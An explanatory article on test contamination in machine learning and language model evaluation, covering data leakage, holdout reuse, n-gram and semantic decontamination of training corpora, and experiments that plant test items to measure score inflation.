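# Contamination controls in language model evaluation: from train/test splits to agents that write their own skills

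## Held-out tests and leakage before large language models

Contamination controls are measures meant to keep the content of a test away from the machine learning system being tested. A test score estimates how often the system will be right on new cases. The estimate goes wrong when answers reach the system through the data it learned from, a web search during the test, or notes that another program prepared for it from similar tasks. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have created new routes for answers to get through, but the basic control is much older. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have long divided their data into a part to learn from and a part to test on, and have long known several ways in which the division fails.

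### Training, validation and test sets

To build a spam filter, a developer collects old emails, labels each one with the correct answer ("spam" or "not spam"), and runs an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the filter until its outputs match the labels. A program that stored every email with its label would also match them all, but it would have no basis for classifying a new email. A high score on the examples used to build the filter therefore doesn't show whether it has learned a useful rule or memorized the answers. Overfitting means fitting the peculiarities of the examples at the expense of new cases, and practitioners detect it by scoring the system on examples that were not used to build it.

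Scientists often skip this precaution. *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist for research that relies on machine learning, cites a review by Poldrack and colleagues of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patient outcomes. In 45 of them, the only evidence was how well the model fitted the data used to build it.

Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. The algorithm learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to compare versions of the model and make choices that the algorithm does not, such as how large the model should be or when to stop training. The winning version's validation score tends to be too high because its lead is partly luck; even among ten equally good versions, one would score highest by chance. The developer therefore measures final performance on the test set, which neither the algorithm nor the developer has used before,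 and does so only once, at the end. Some authors swap the names "validation" and "test".

When examples are scarce, developers often use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. They split the data into, for example, ten parts (folds), train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test. In *Predictive Models on Random Data*, a Data Skeptic podcast interview, the data scientist Claudia Perlich described how this procedure can mislead. Suppose three of 100 patients are ill, each in a different fold. When the test fold contains an ill patient, the 90 training patients include two who are ill, or 2.2%; otherwise they include three, or 3.3%. A model that predicts only the average rate in its training data will therefore predict slightly less illness for the folds that contain an ill patient. If the developer trains a second model on those predictions,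 it can score well just by reversing them. In Perlich's simulations, this produced excellent scores on randomly generated data, but performance on fresh data was at chance level.

### How much a leak adds to a score

Suppose that a share c of the test items has leaked. The system answers a fraction a of the unseen items correctly and a fraction m of the leaked ones. Its score on the whole test is the weighted average of the two:

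score = (1 − c)a + cm = a + c(m − a)

Leakage adds c(m − a) to the true accuracy. If a fifth of the test has leaked (c = 0.2), true accuracy is 60% (a), and accuracy on the leaked items is 95% (m), leakage adds 0.2 × 35 = 7 points, and measured accuracy rises from 60% to 67%. A rival system with a true accuracy of 65% and no leaked items would score lower despite being more accurate.

An evaluator who sees only the 67% cannot tell this case from a clean test of a better system. Correcting the score requires values for c and m, which are usually unknown, and the assumption that leaked items are no easier or harder than the rest. The same leak adds 7 points for a system at 60% but less than half a point for one at 93%, because the stronger system has less room to gain from memorization. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on hard tests, where scores without leakage are low.

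### Where leakage comes from

The standard account of leakage is *Leakage in data mining* (2012), by Kaufman and colleagues, an extended version of a 2011 conference paper. They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target, the thing to be predicted, that should not legitimately be available to learn from. They classify cases by where the information enters. In a data table, it can enter through a feature (a column) that copies the label, stands in for it, or records something that happens only afterwards. It can also enter through training examples (rows) that carry information about test rows. In both cases, the rule is that the system must not learn from anything that postdates or depends on what it is to predict. To enforce this rule, Kaufman and colleagues propose two steps. Data is first marked, as it comes in, with the predictions it may legitimately be used for.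 A "learn-predict separation" then denies the learning stage access to anything that is off limits for the predictions to come.

Columns that break the rule can look reasonable. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) mentions a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included patients' use of blood-pressure drugs. A new patient has no such prescription yet, and for a patient who does, there is nothing left to predict. Perlich, one of Kaufman's co-authors, told Data Skeptic about a model at Amazon meant to find likely jewelry buyers from their purchases in other categories. The model ranked people who had bought nothing else as the best prospects. Customers enter the database only by buying something, so those with no other purchases must have bought jewelry. The problem disappears if the developers use time stamps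 to predict next quarter's purchases from those made so far.

Her other example is harder to guard against. In a Siemens Medical competition to detect breast cancer from features of medical images, Perlich's team found that adding the patient's identification number, which should have been random, improved the model by about 30%. The organizers had pooled data from four places, and the numbers fell into four blocks. About 30% of the patients in the lowest block had cancer and none in the highest did, because one source was a treatment center and another a screening center. Deleting the number would not have fixed the problem, because each site's machine produced images with a different gray level, which a model could use to identify the site.

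A held-out test does not reveal this kind of leakage because the test rows come from the same table and contain the same artifact, so the model does just as well on them. Splitting the data protects against memorized examples, but not against a pattern that runs through the whole dataset and is absent outside it. Perlich's defense is to know the subject well enough to distrust results that are too good, such as a model that gave five percent of people a better than 90% chance of clicking on an advertisement.

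### Dividing the data correctly

Other failures do lie in the split, and a developer can prevent them by dividing the data differently. The easiest mistake to make is choosing features before splitting. In a dataset of 100 patients, half of them ill, with 10,000 yes/no measurements that are pure noise, the best measurement will agree with the diagnosis for about 69 patients by chance. A researcher who picks that measurement before splitting will find that it also agrees for about 69% of the patients in the test half, and will wrongly report that it predicts the illness. If the researcher splits first and searches only the training half, the best measurement there may agree for 38 of the 50 patients, but in the test half it will agree for about 25 of 50, as expected by chance. In *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, Ghani, Walsh and Wang (2020) recommend that developers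 "first split into train and test sets" and then do everything else. They give the same advice for filling in missing values and rescaling columns, because an average or a maximum computed over all the data includes information from the test set.

Duplicates are a more direct problem, because a system can answer from memory if the same record is on both sides of the split. Researchers sometimes create duplicates by repeating the records of ill patients to balance a dataset that has few of them. If they do this before splitting, copies of one patient's record end up on both sides. Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for checking biomedical models, points out that near-copies require judgment. Researchers must decide how to represent each record, which records count as a match, and how similar is too similar, and no statistical test settles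 those choices. Training sets that copy much of the web require the same judgment on a far larger scale.

Even quite different records can leak information between training and test sets if they come from the same person. A well-known collection of chest X-rays contains 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. If a developer splits it at random by image, many patients will have images in both the training and test sets, and a model can score better by recognizing a patient's anatomy instead of disease. Essays by one author raise the same problem for a program that grades writing, as do proteins of one family for a program that predicts what a protein does. The remedy is to split by group, so that all the records of a patient, author or family go into the same set, but this is hard when nobody knows what the groups are. Kapoor and Narayanan note that whether a group split is necessary depends on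 the claim being tested. A hearing aid that adapts to its owner can fairly be tested on new recordings of that owner, while a diagnostic tool for new patients needs new patients in its test.

Data ordered in time should be split by date, so that the system trains on everything before a certain day and is tested only on what came after. A random split would let it train on Wednesday's data to predict Tuesday's. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024), a review of research on leakage, describes work on the operation of computer systems in which a random split gave misleadingly higher performance than a split by time. Ordinary cross-validation has the same problem because it shuffles the data.

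A date split has details of its own. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a study that predicts students' results from the logs of online courses, puts the rule as a formula. Let τ(r) be the time of a record r, and t the moment of prediction. For student i, with records Rᵢ, the model may use only

{r in Rᵢ : τ(r) ≤ t}

and the developer must make this cut before computing any totals or averages. A student's logins for the whole term, added up first, still contain the later weeks whatever one deletes afterwards. Ghani and colleagues add that the date of an event may be the wrong one to use. A payment made today may take a month to appear in the database, and a model in real use would not see it until then. Labels can straddle the line too. If the label is whether a borrower defaults within 90 days, then a loan made the week before the cut has a label that depends on the test period,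 and the developer has to leave a gap between the two periods.

Reading the code carefully is not enough to catch leakage, because there are so many ways to introduce it. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes a system for detecting money laundering in payments, reports that automated tests designed to break the time rule in the system's data processing found defects that human reviewers had missed.

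### How often published research fails on this

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which scientists had checked the machine learning studies of their own field. Every review found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this number as a lower bound because fields use different names for the same errors, which makes a systematic search difficult, and because most reviewers had read the papers without the code. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

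These counts don't show how common the problems are, because the list includes only reviews that found some. The share of papers with problems varies widely between reviews. Reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 papers that predict court decisions and other legal matters, and in 11 of 58 software engineering papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies on civil war prediction, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four papers that made this comparison had leaks. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two misused a dataset with missing values already filled in, and the fourth used proxies for the outcome as features. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Readers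 could not have spotted any of these errors from the papers alone, because they were in the code and the data.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with prediction contests, in which an impartial organizer keeps the test data from entrants until the end. A scientist building a model normally has the entire dataset on the same computer. Withholding the test data from the model's builder prevents most of the errors described so far. However, the organizer still gives out scores, and entrants can learn something about the test data from each one.

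### One test set, many attempts

How much harm repeated scoring can do depends on when the candidates were chosen. Take a test of n items, drawn independently from the cases of interest, and a system chosen without any knowledge of them. Let p be its true accuracy and q its score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance of a large gap between them:

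P(|q − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Now take K systems, all fixed before anyone scores them. The chance that at least one shows a gap of t or more is at most the sum of the K separate chances, 2K·exp(−2nt²). Setting this sum equal to d, the risk one is prepared to run, and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − d, every one of the K scores lies within

√( ln(2K/d) / (2n) )

of the true accuracy. For a test of 100 items and d = 0.05, this comes to about 14 points for one candidate and about 20 for 50. These are ceilings. In a typical run with 50 systems that all have a true accuracy of 60%, the best will score around 71% on 100 items, which is still a sizeable reward for luck. Longer tests help a great deal: on 10,000 items, even a million candidates fixed in advance would stay within 3 points.

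The guarantee fails once people choose candidates after seeing earlier scores. Suppose an entrant who knows nothing about the subject faces a secret test of 100 yes/no questions. The entrant submits 101 sheets of random answers, gets a score for each, and reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%. If the entrant then submits the majority answer to each question, that final sheet will score about 79% on this test and 50% on any other. For 102 candidates fixed in advance, the bound on the gap would be 20 points. The gap here is 29 points because the entrant built the last candidate using the scores, which depend on the test items.

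The guarantee weakens when an analyst chooses each candidate in response to earlier scores, because K must then count every candidate the analyst could have reached. A score on 100 items can take 101 values, so after ten scores there are up to 101¹⁰ possible eleventh candidates. The bound for the eleventh candidate is then about 50 points, which is useless, compared with 17 points for eleven candidates fixed in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, make the argument in general form: if all the feedback so far fits into k bits, the analyst can be in at most 2ᵏ situations, so the guarantee weakens less when the feedback reveals less.

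Apicella and colleagues would not call any of this leakage. In their view, no knowledge passes from the test into the training stage, and only the evaluation is flawed, because too many comparisons are made on the same data. That fairly describes someone who scores 50 finished systems and reports the best, but it fits the coin-flip entrant badly, because all the information in that entrant's final answers comes from the test.

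The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues rations that information. The analyst may do anything with the training set, but can query the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as the accuracy of a new model, the algorithm compares its values on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, the analyst receives only a confirmation, which is a single bit. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted, and the analyst receives the held-out value with random noise added. The noise follows the rules of differential privacy, a technique developed to publish statistics without exposing any individual's record, so no single test item has much influence on the reply and the analyst has little to fit. For independently drawn data, the number of questions the algorithm can answer reliably grows exponentially with n, provided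 that the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) presents an alternative that gives only yes-or-no replies.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar way to limit what entrants learn from public competition leaderboards. Organizers had been relying on rules of thumb, such as rounding scores or limiting the number of submissions per day. Under the Ladder, entrants see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin; otherwise, they see the old score again. Someone submitting the coin-flip sheets would get the same score back for most of them and learn nothing. Blum and Hardt proved guarantees for the method and tried it on real submissions to Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests. Entrants can weaken the protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports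 that keeping the error within ε takes a number of test items that grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as many items as one, and halving the error requires about eight times as many.

ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, was the best place to measure the damage that reusing a test set does in practice, because image recognition researchers had been tuning their models against the same test images for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed, and models that had improved on the old images had improved at least as much on the new ones. If years of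 tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the most recent models should have had the largest drops. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop instead to the new images being slightly harder. The old test was still reliable for ranking models, but its accuracy figures did not carry over even to a close imitation. These results are reassuring about reusing a test, but only when its items have stayed out of the training data.

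Language models made that condition hard to meet. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this in pretraining, a long first phase of training on an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the public web, where tests and their answers also circulate. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as a file system, web search or a shell (a command line for running programs). It issues a command, reads the result and continues from there. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model work this way, and a developer can change it without changing the weights. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for one kind of task.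 Both people and agents write skills, and an agent can write one from solved examples and revise it based on test scores.

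## Searching training data for test items, from 2019

Test authors could once count on developers not to train on the test set, because developers usually trained on the training file that came with the test. This changed when developers began pretraining on web text, because a developer who copies billions of web pages also copies any test items on them, whichever file the author put them in.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways test material gets into training data. Many authors build a test from text that is already online, such as film reviews or news articles with their summaries, so the raw material can be in the training data before the test exists. Others upload the finished test, for example to the code-sharing site GitHub, and a later web crawl picks it up. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin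 Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, adds two more: public training datasets that include a test's evaluation items, and synthetic data (text written by a language model) based on test problems.

Developers use programs to search the training data for test items, because nobody can read trillions of words. They call the search and the deletion that follows "decontamination", and only someone who has the training data can do it.

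### How the search works

Most of these programs look for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Two writers seldom produce the same 13 words in a row by chance, so a long shared run suggests that the texts have a common source.

The program first normalizes all the text, typically by putting it in lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, so that copies match even if their formatting differs. It then lists every n-gram, or run of n consecutive words, in each test item and builds an index of which items contain each one. Developers usually index the test rather than the training corpus because the test is far smaller and fits in memory. Next, the program looks up every n-gram from each training document in the index. When it finds a match, it scores how much of the test item the document contains. The developer then either deletes the documents with high scores or keeps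 them and reports the model's results separately for clean and overlapping test items.

The question "What is the boiling point of water at the top of Mount Everest?", with the answer 71 °C, has 13 words and therefore nine 5-grams, from "what is the boiling point" to "the top of mount everest". A quiz page that copies the question contains all nine. A chemistry page that asks "What is the boiling point of water at sea level?" contains the first four, so a rule that flags any shared 5-gram would wrongly flag it, even though its question and answer are different. A climber's blog that includes the words "on Everest's summit, water boils at about 71 degrees" contains the answer but shares no 5-gram with the question, so the search misses it.

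Longer n-grams produce fewer false matches but miss more reworded copies. With n = 13 the question has a single n-gram, which appears in neither the chemistry page nor a quiz page that writes "summit" instead of "top". With n = 5 the quiz page contains five of the question's nine n-grams and the chemistry page contains four, which leaves little room for a cutoff between them.

Many programs therefore give each n-gram g a weight w(g) and compute

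overlap = (sum of w(g) over the item's n-grams found in the document) / (sum of w(g) over all the item's n-grams)

A common weight for an n-gram is log(N/f), where N is the number of texts and f is the number that contain it. Stock phrases such as "what is the boiling point" therefore count less than rare ones.

It also helps to check for the answer. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, a report on a small model for robots and cars, use 5-grams and combine two overlaps:

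score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

They count an item as contaminated if the score reaches 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reaches 0.5, and settle borderline cases by special rules and by hand. If the n-grams in the Everest question had equal weight, the chemistry page would score 0.75 × 4/9 = 0.33 and would not be flagged. The reworded quiz page, if it also gave the answer, would score 0.75 × 5/9 + 0.25 = 0.67 and would be flagged for its answer overlap. A page with the exact question but no answer would score 0.75, just below the 0.8 cutoff.

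Other developers measure overlap differently. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) follows OpenAI's method for GPT-4 and looks for strings of 50 characters, flagging a document that contains three of them from one test item. It found considerable overlap only for two tests based on Brazilian university entrance exams, which many websites reprint. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's model Gopher, compares whole documents by Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. This works well for tests made of long passages but poorly for short questions. If a page with 1,000 5-grams contains the entire Everest question, which has nine, the similarity is only 0.009.

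Developers can delete test items from training data only before training, so deletion covers only tests that exist by then. *Scaling Language Models* points out that new benchmarks (published tests for comparing models) keep appearing and that retraining is expensive. Even after training, developers can report scores separately for test items that overlap with the training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which compares ways of selecting training text, dropped 163 test items that shared a 13-gram with one corpus, and the advantage of its preferred method went from 2.05 to 2.10 points. Leaks that a 13-gram search can find therefore don't explain that advantage.

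### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI made an early check of this kind for GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). It had trained the model on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages that left out Wikipedia because so many tests draw on it. To measure overlap, OpenAI stored WebText's 8-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether a string is in a set, with a tiny risk of false positives. It then looked up each test's 8-grams. For common language modeling tests, an average of 3.2% of the test's 8-grams also occurred in WebText. The average overlap with the tests' own training sets was higher, at 5.9%, so test text was already leaking into training data before models were trained on the web.

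GPT-3's training data was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2's and drew heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI searched the data for overlaps with its benchmarks before training and tried to remove them all, but a bug left some in. When OpenAI discovered the bug, retraining the model would have cost too much.

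They instead reported results separately on a clean version of each benchmark, which left out every item that shared a 13-gram with the training data and every item shorter than 13 words that appeared there in full. The rule was deliberately strict. It flagged 61% of ReCoRD, a reading test built from news articles, and 29% of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. On some other reading tests it flagged more than 90% of the items because the passages came from the web, even though the questions did not appear in the training data.

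GPT-3 scored about three points lower on the clean part of PIQA than on the whole test, probably because the clean items were harder. Memorization of the other items could also explain the gap, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar one. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), on Google's model FLAN, also warns that the clean items may not be a fair sample of the test. FLAN's developers searched a corpus almost five times the size of GPT-3's. They also counted the PIQA items in which both the problem and its solution overlapped with the corpus, and found 93 of 1,838, or 5%.

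### Questions with and without their answers

That last count is more informative than the overall rate, because a leaked question does much less harm without its answer. Dodge and colleagues therefore searched for the inputs and labels of each test separately in their audit of C4, a cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl. C4 has 365 million documents, and Google had trained its T5 models on it. They looked for exact matches after normalizing capitals and punctuation, rather than for shared n-grams.

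In tests that ask a model to write a text, such as a summary, between 1.87% and 24.88% of the reference texts were in C4. For classification tests, the researchers searched for the inputs. The highest and lowest rates both came from QNLI, which asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. The researchers found no case in which C4 had picked up inputs together with labels from an uploaded test file. A later audit of ten corpora, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), also found test items in the training data, including items from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense.

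Matches can be input-only, label-only or input-and-label. For the Everest question, an input-only match would be a page that asks it without answering. Training on that page may help the model a little, because it practices predicting the question's words, but the model still has to know the answer. A label-only match would be any page that contains "71 °C" without the question, which teaches the model nothing about Everest. An input-and-label match contains both, so the model can answer from memory. When the label is a whole summary, a label-only match can be almost as bad as an input-and-label match, because the model can reproduce the summary without summarizing anything. Dodge and colleagues conclude that a test whose labels are in the corpus no longer has a valid split and is unsuitable for evaluating the model.

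A high rate can mean different things depending on whether the input, the label or both matched. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (Chesnokov and Mingazov, 2026) tests whether a model can find the right piece of code for a question in Russian about 1C, a business software platform. The 13-gram rule flagged 22.83% of a set of 530 questions taken from a catalog of code snippets. Label-only matches, in which only the code shared a run with the training data, made up 14.15% of the set, often because 1C programs repeat the same boilerplate. Another 6.60% were input-only matches, in which only the question matched, and 2.08%, or 11 questions, matched on both sides. All 46 questions whose own text matched were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array", for which the rule compares the entire text. No question appeared in the training data together with its exact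 code. Removing every flagged item raised the model's main score slightly, from 0.5992 to 0.6011.

Label-only matches are not always harmless, even for short answers. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2021) examined popular sets of trivia-style questions whose creators had made the training and test splits. Between 60% and 70% of the test answers also occurred as answers in the training set, and about 30% of the test questions had a reworded near-duplicate there. Models did far worse on questions without such a near-duplicate. A model that has learned which few thousand names and places tend to be answers can guess from a much smaller set, and a search for copied questions would not detect this.

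### What developers report now

The Allen Institute for AI publishes a search program called decon, which several developers now use. *K2-Horizon* runs it with 8-token n-grams instead of the default 5, so a match needs a longer overlap. When the program finds a shared 8-gram, it extends the match token by token and scores the result, giving rare n-grams more weight and requiring closer matches for short items. It scores the question, the answer and any accompanying passage separately, so a document that copies only the question gets a lower score than one that copies everything. The K2-Horizon developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or more. Their main count is 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and most of the matches were near-exact copies. Two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, account for 84.6% of the matches.

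The developers searched the training data for matches to all 208 entries in their benchmark registry but deleted matches for only 27, which make up the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. The training data may still contain test items from the other 181 entries.

*FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for filtering web text, used the same program on about 62 million documents and removed 243 of them, or four in a million. The error in a score depends instead on the share of the test that leaked. The 243 documents contained 517 test items, including 322 from MMLU, or about 2% of that test's 14,042 questions. A later stage of FLUX uses a classifier that favors documents resembling the training examples of the same nine benchmarks. This is legitimate because it relies on the training sets, but it makes the corpus more like the tests, and a search for copies would not detect that.

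Developers of agents run the same search on training tasks. For *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write thousands of exercises for agents that work in a command line. They compared every run of 13 consecutive tokens in the exercise descriptions with the task descriptions in two versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of the same skill, and found no overlap. Of six other training sets they checked, one overlapped, in 0.2% and 0.5% of its tasks for the two versions. The lack of overlap in *TMAX* is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison leaves out the solutions and the files that check them, and a language model that had memorized a Terminal-Bench task would probably restate it in new words.

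A search can also remove too much training data. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, built a small model that detects unsafe prompts. Their first search rule matched runs of four characters and would have deleted 92–96% of the candidate training examples, so they switched to runs of three words. A strict version of the new rule still deleted too many harmless examples that they had deliberately written on the same topics as the harmful ones. For most of the corpus, they therefore deleted only exact matches of at least 40 characters and flagged near matches for later inspection.

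After training, Oblakov and colleagues checked that their scan could find test items they had planted, then scanned the corpus again. Of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, one of the tests used in the original search, 21.3% still overlapped with the training data, and 176 of them were substantive word-for-word matches. Removing the exact matches changed the model's score only from 0.8229 to 0.8230, and a much stricter cut lowered it to 0.809. On a second test, with 27.1% overlap, the model had caught all but four of 4,417 attacks, and no removal could change the result. They point out that this stability proves little, because a model with almost no errors scores the same on any part of the test.

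### Paraphrases, translations and synthetic data

That second test consists of attacks in Russian, which have also been translated into English. The same search found 27.1% overlap for the Russian items and 0.07% for the English ones. A model that works in both languages may well do better on the English items if it trained on the Russian ones, but the two versions share almost no runs of words.

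Translation is now a common way to produce training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus of machine translations into 36 languages, which its developers searched for test items by matching n-grams of 8 to 13 tokens. They note that such a search can miss translated test items, which can still inflate scores. *K2-Horizon* gives the same warning about its own search, and its training data includes translated questions and answers as well as about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. A language model that writes exercises can reproduce memorized test items, usually in different words, without anyone involved knowing.

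In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model paraphrase or translate the items of well-known tests so that n-gram searches could no longer find them. They then trained a model with 13 billion parameters on the results, and it matched GPT-4, a far larger model, on those tests. They also proposed a better search, which finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test item and uses a strong language model to check whether they are the same problem in other words. In two public corpora, this search found matches for 8–18% of the items in HumanEval, a programming test.

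To find texts close in meaning, the program uses a neural network to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are in direction, with a maximum of 1. For IronLLM, Yang and colleagues passed every pair above 0.8 to a language model and then to a person. They ran this check only on the instructions used in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected dataset) and relied on n-grams for the pretraining corpus. After they removed the items found by either method, the model's score fell by 1.7 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and rose by 2.3 points on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises.

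The most thorough search of this kind is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They used Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and computed embeddings for all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. This alone took eight high-end processors about two days. For each test item, they then had a language model check up to 100 of the closest matches in each dataset for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that, if a model learned to solve them, would let it solve the test item too. They found at least one for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP.

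They then applied published decontamination methods to the duplicate pairs they had found. This is the share that each method would have removed:

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

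Word-for-word copies also got through. One of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo developers have since corrected this.

The finding that standard filters miss reworded items is solid, but the 100% figure for MBPP needs more caution. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against their own labels, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, and with independent errors, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match more than 99% of the time. They had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, so the 100% figure depends on how well that model rejects false matches. The first judge also missed many real duplicates, including 30.4% of one type on CodeForces, so they regard their counts as minimums.

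The definition of a duplicate matters even more. The training data contains a clear copy of one CodeForces problem, in which the solver must find an ordering of numbers with a given "Manhattan value". The copy has the same invented name and the same limits on its inputs. One of the MBPP matches, by contrast, is a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise in programming courses. Deleting everything equivalent to an MBPP problem would remove much of the material people use to learn programming, and it would be strange to test the programming ability of a model trained without it.

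## Experiments that plant test items in training data, from 2022

A search of the training data can estimate the share of the test that leaked, which is c in the formula a + c(m − a). It does not measure m − a, the difference a leak makes to accuracy on the leaked items. To measure that difference, researchers add chosen test items to the training data of one model, train a second model in the same way without them, and compare the scores.

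### How planting experiments work

Researchers first search the training data for the test and remove any overlap they find. They then pick test items at random, add a set number of copies of each to the training data, and leave the other items out. With one contaminated and one clean model, they can make two comparisons:

effect on planted items = contaminated model's score − clean model's score, on the planted items

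spillover = the same difference, on the unplanted items

The second comparison is needed because a test item is also a good practice example. A model that improves only on the planted items has learned those answers, while one that improves equally on the others has learned something about the task. To separate the two effects, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) includes models trained on fresh examples of the same task. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses control models fine-tuned on a test's official training set.

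Researchers can use less compute by training only one model and comparing its scores on planted and unplanted items. Choosing the planted items at random makes the two groups equally hard on average. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) used this design with several groups of questions, each planted a different number of times. The comparison understates the effect if training on the planted items also improves scores on the unplanted ones. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training a separate model for each number of copies, but the compute required limited the study to models of at most 344 million parameters.

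Other researchers save money by starting from an existing model. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that such a model may already have been trained on the test, in which case the experiment measures only the effect of the added exposure.

### Memorization without a higher score

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, distinguished memorization, in which a model can reproduce a leaked test item or its label, from exploitation, in which having seen the item raises the model's score on it. They trained BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labeled test examples. To measure memorization, they tested how much more often BERT filled in the correct label for planted examples than for unplanted ones before fine-tuning. To measure exploitation, they then fine-tuned BERT on the task's training set and compared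 its accuracy on the same two groups.

Both measures rose with the number of copies. With 200 copies of examples from SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. But the two measures did not always match. When Magar and Schwartz planted 100 copies among 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorization was 15 points and exploitation less than one. The model had memorized some of the labels, but this barely improved its accuracy on those examples after fine-tuning. In another run, with the examples in the first third of training, exploitation reached 17 points and exceeded memorization. Whether a model can recite an item is therefore a poor guide to whether its score is inflated, and can mislead in either direction.

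### Copies, labels and model size

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment on translation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and planted 1, 10 or 100 copies of the 2023 test from WMT, an annual translation competition. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures n-gram overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When they planted each sentence together with its translation, scores rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much. Little of this gain came from better translation, since the gain on the 2023 test was up to 26 points larger than the gain on the 2024 test, which they had not planted.

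Planting only the original sentences, or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects, and extra copies made little difference. Planting both sides as separate texts raised scores more than planting the translations alone, but less than planting matched pairs. The models could evidently make some connection between a sentence and its translation without seeing them together. If an overlap search finds an input-only match and a label-only match for the same item, the leak may therefore be more harmful than either match suggests.

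In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same advantage for complete items with a much smaller model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. On SQuAD, a reading test, the model scored 9.1 without planting, 9.8 when the training data contained the test's text, and 11.5 when it also contained the prompts and answers. On SST-2, which has only two possible labels, the text alone helped more than text with labels. This exception is weak evidence, because the clean model scored 48% on SST-2, about the level of guessing.

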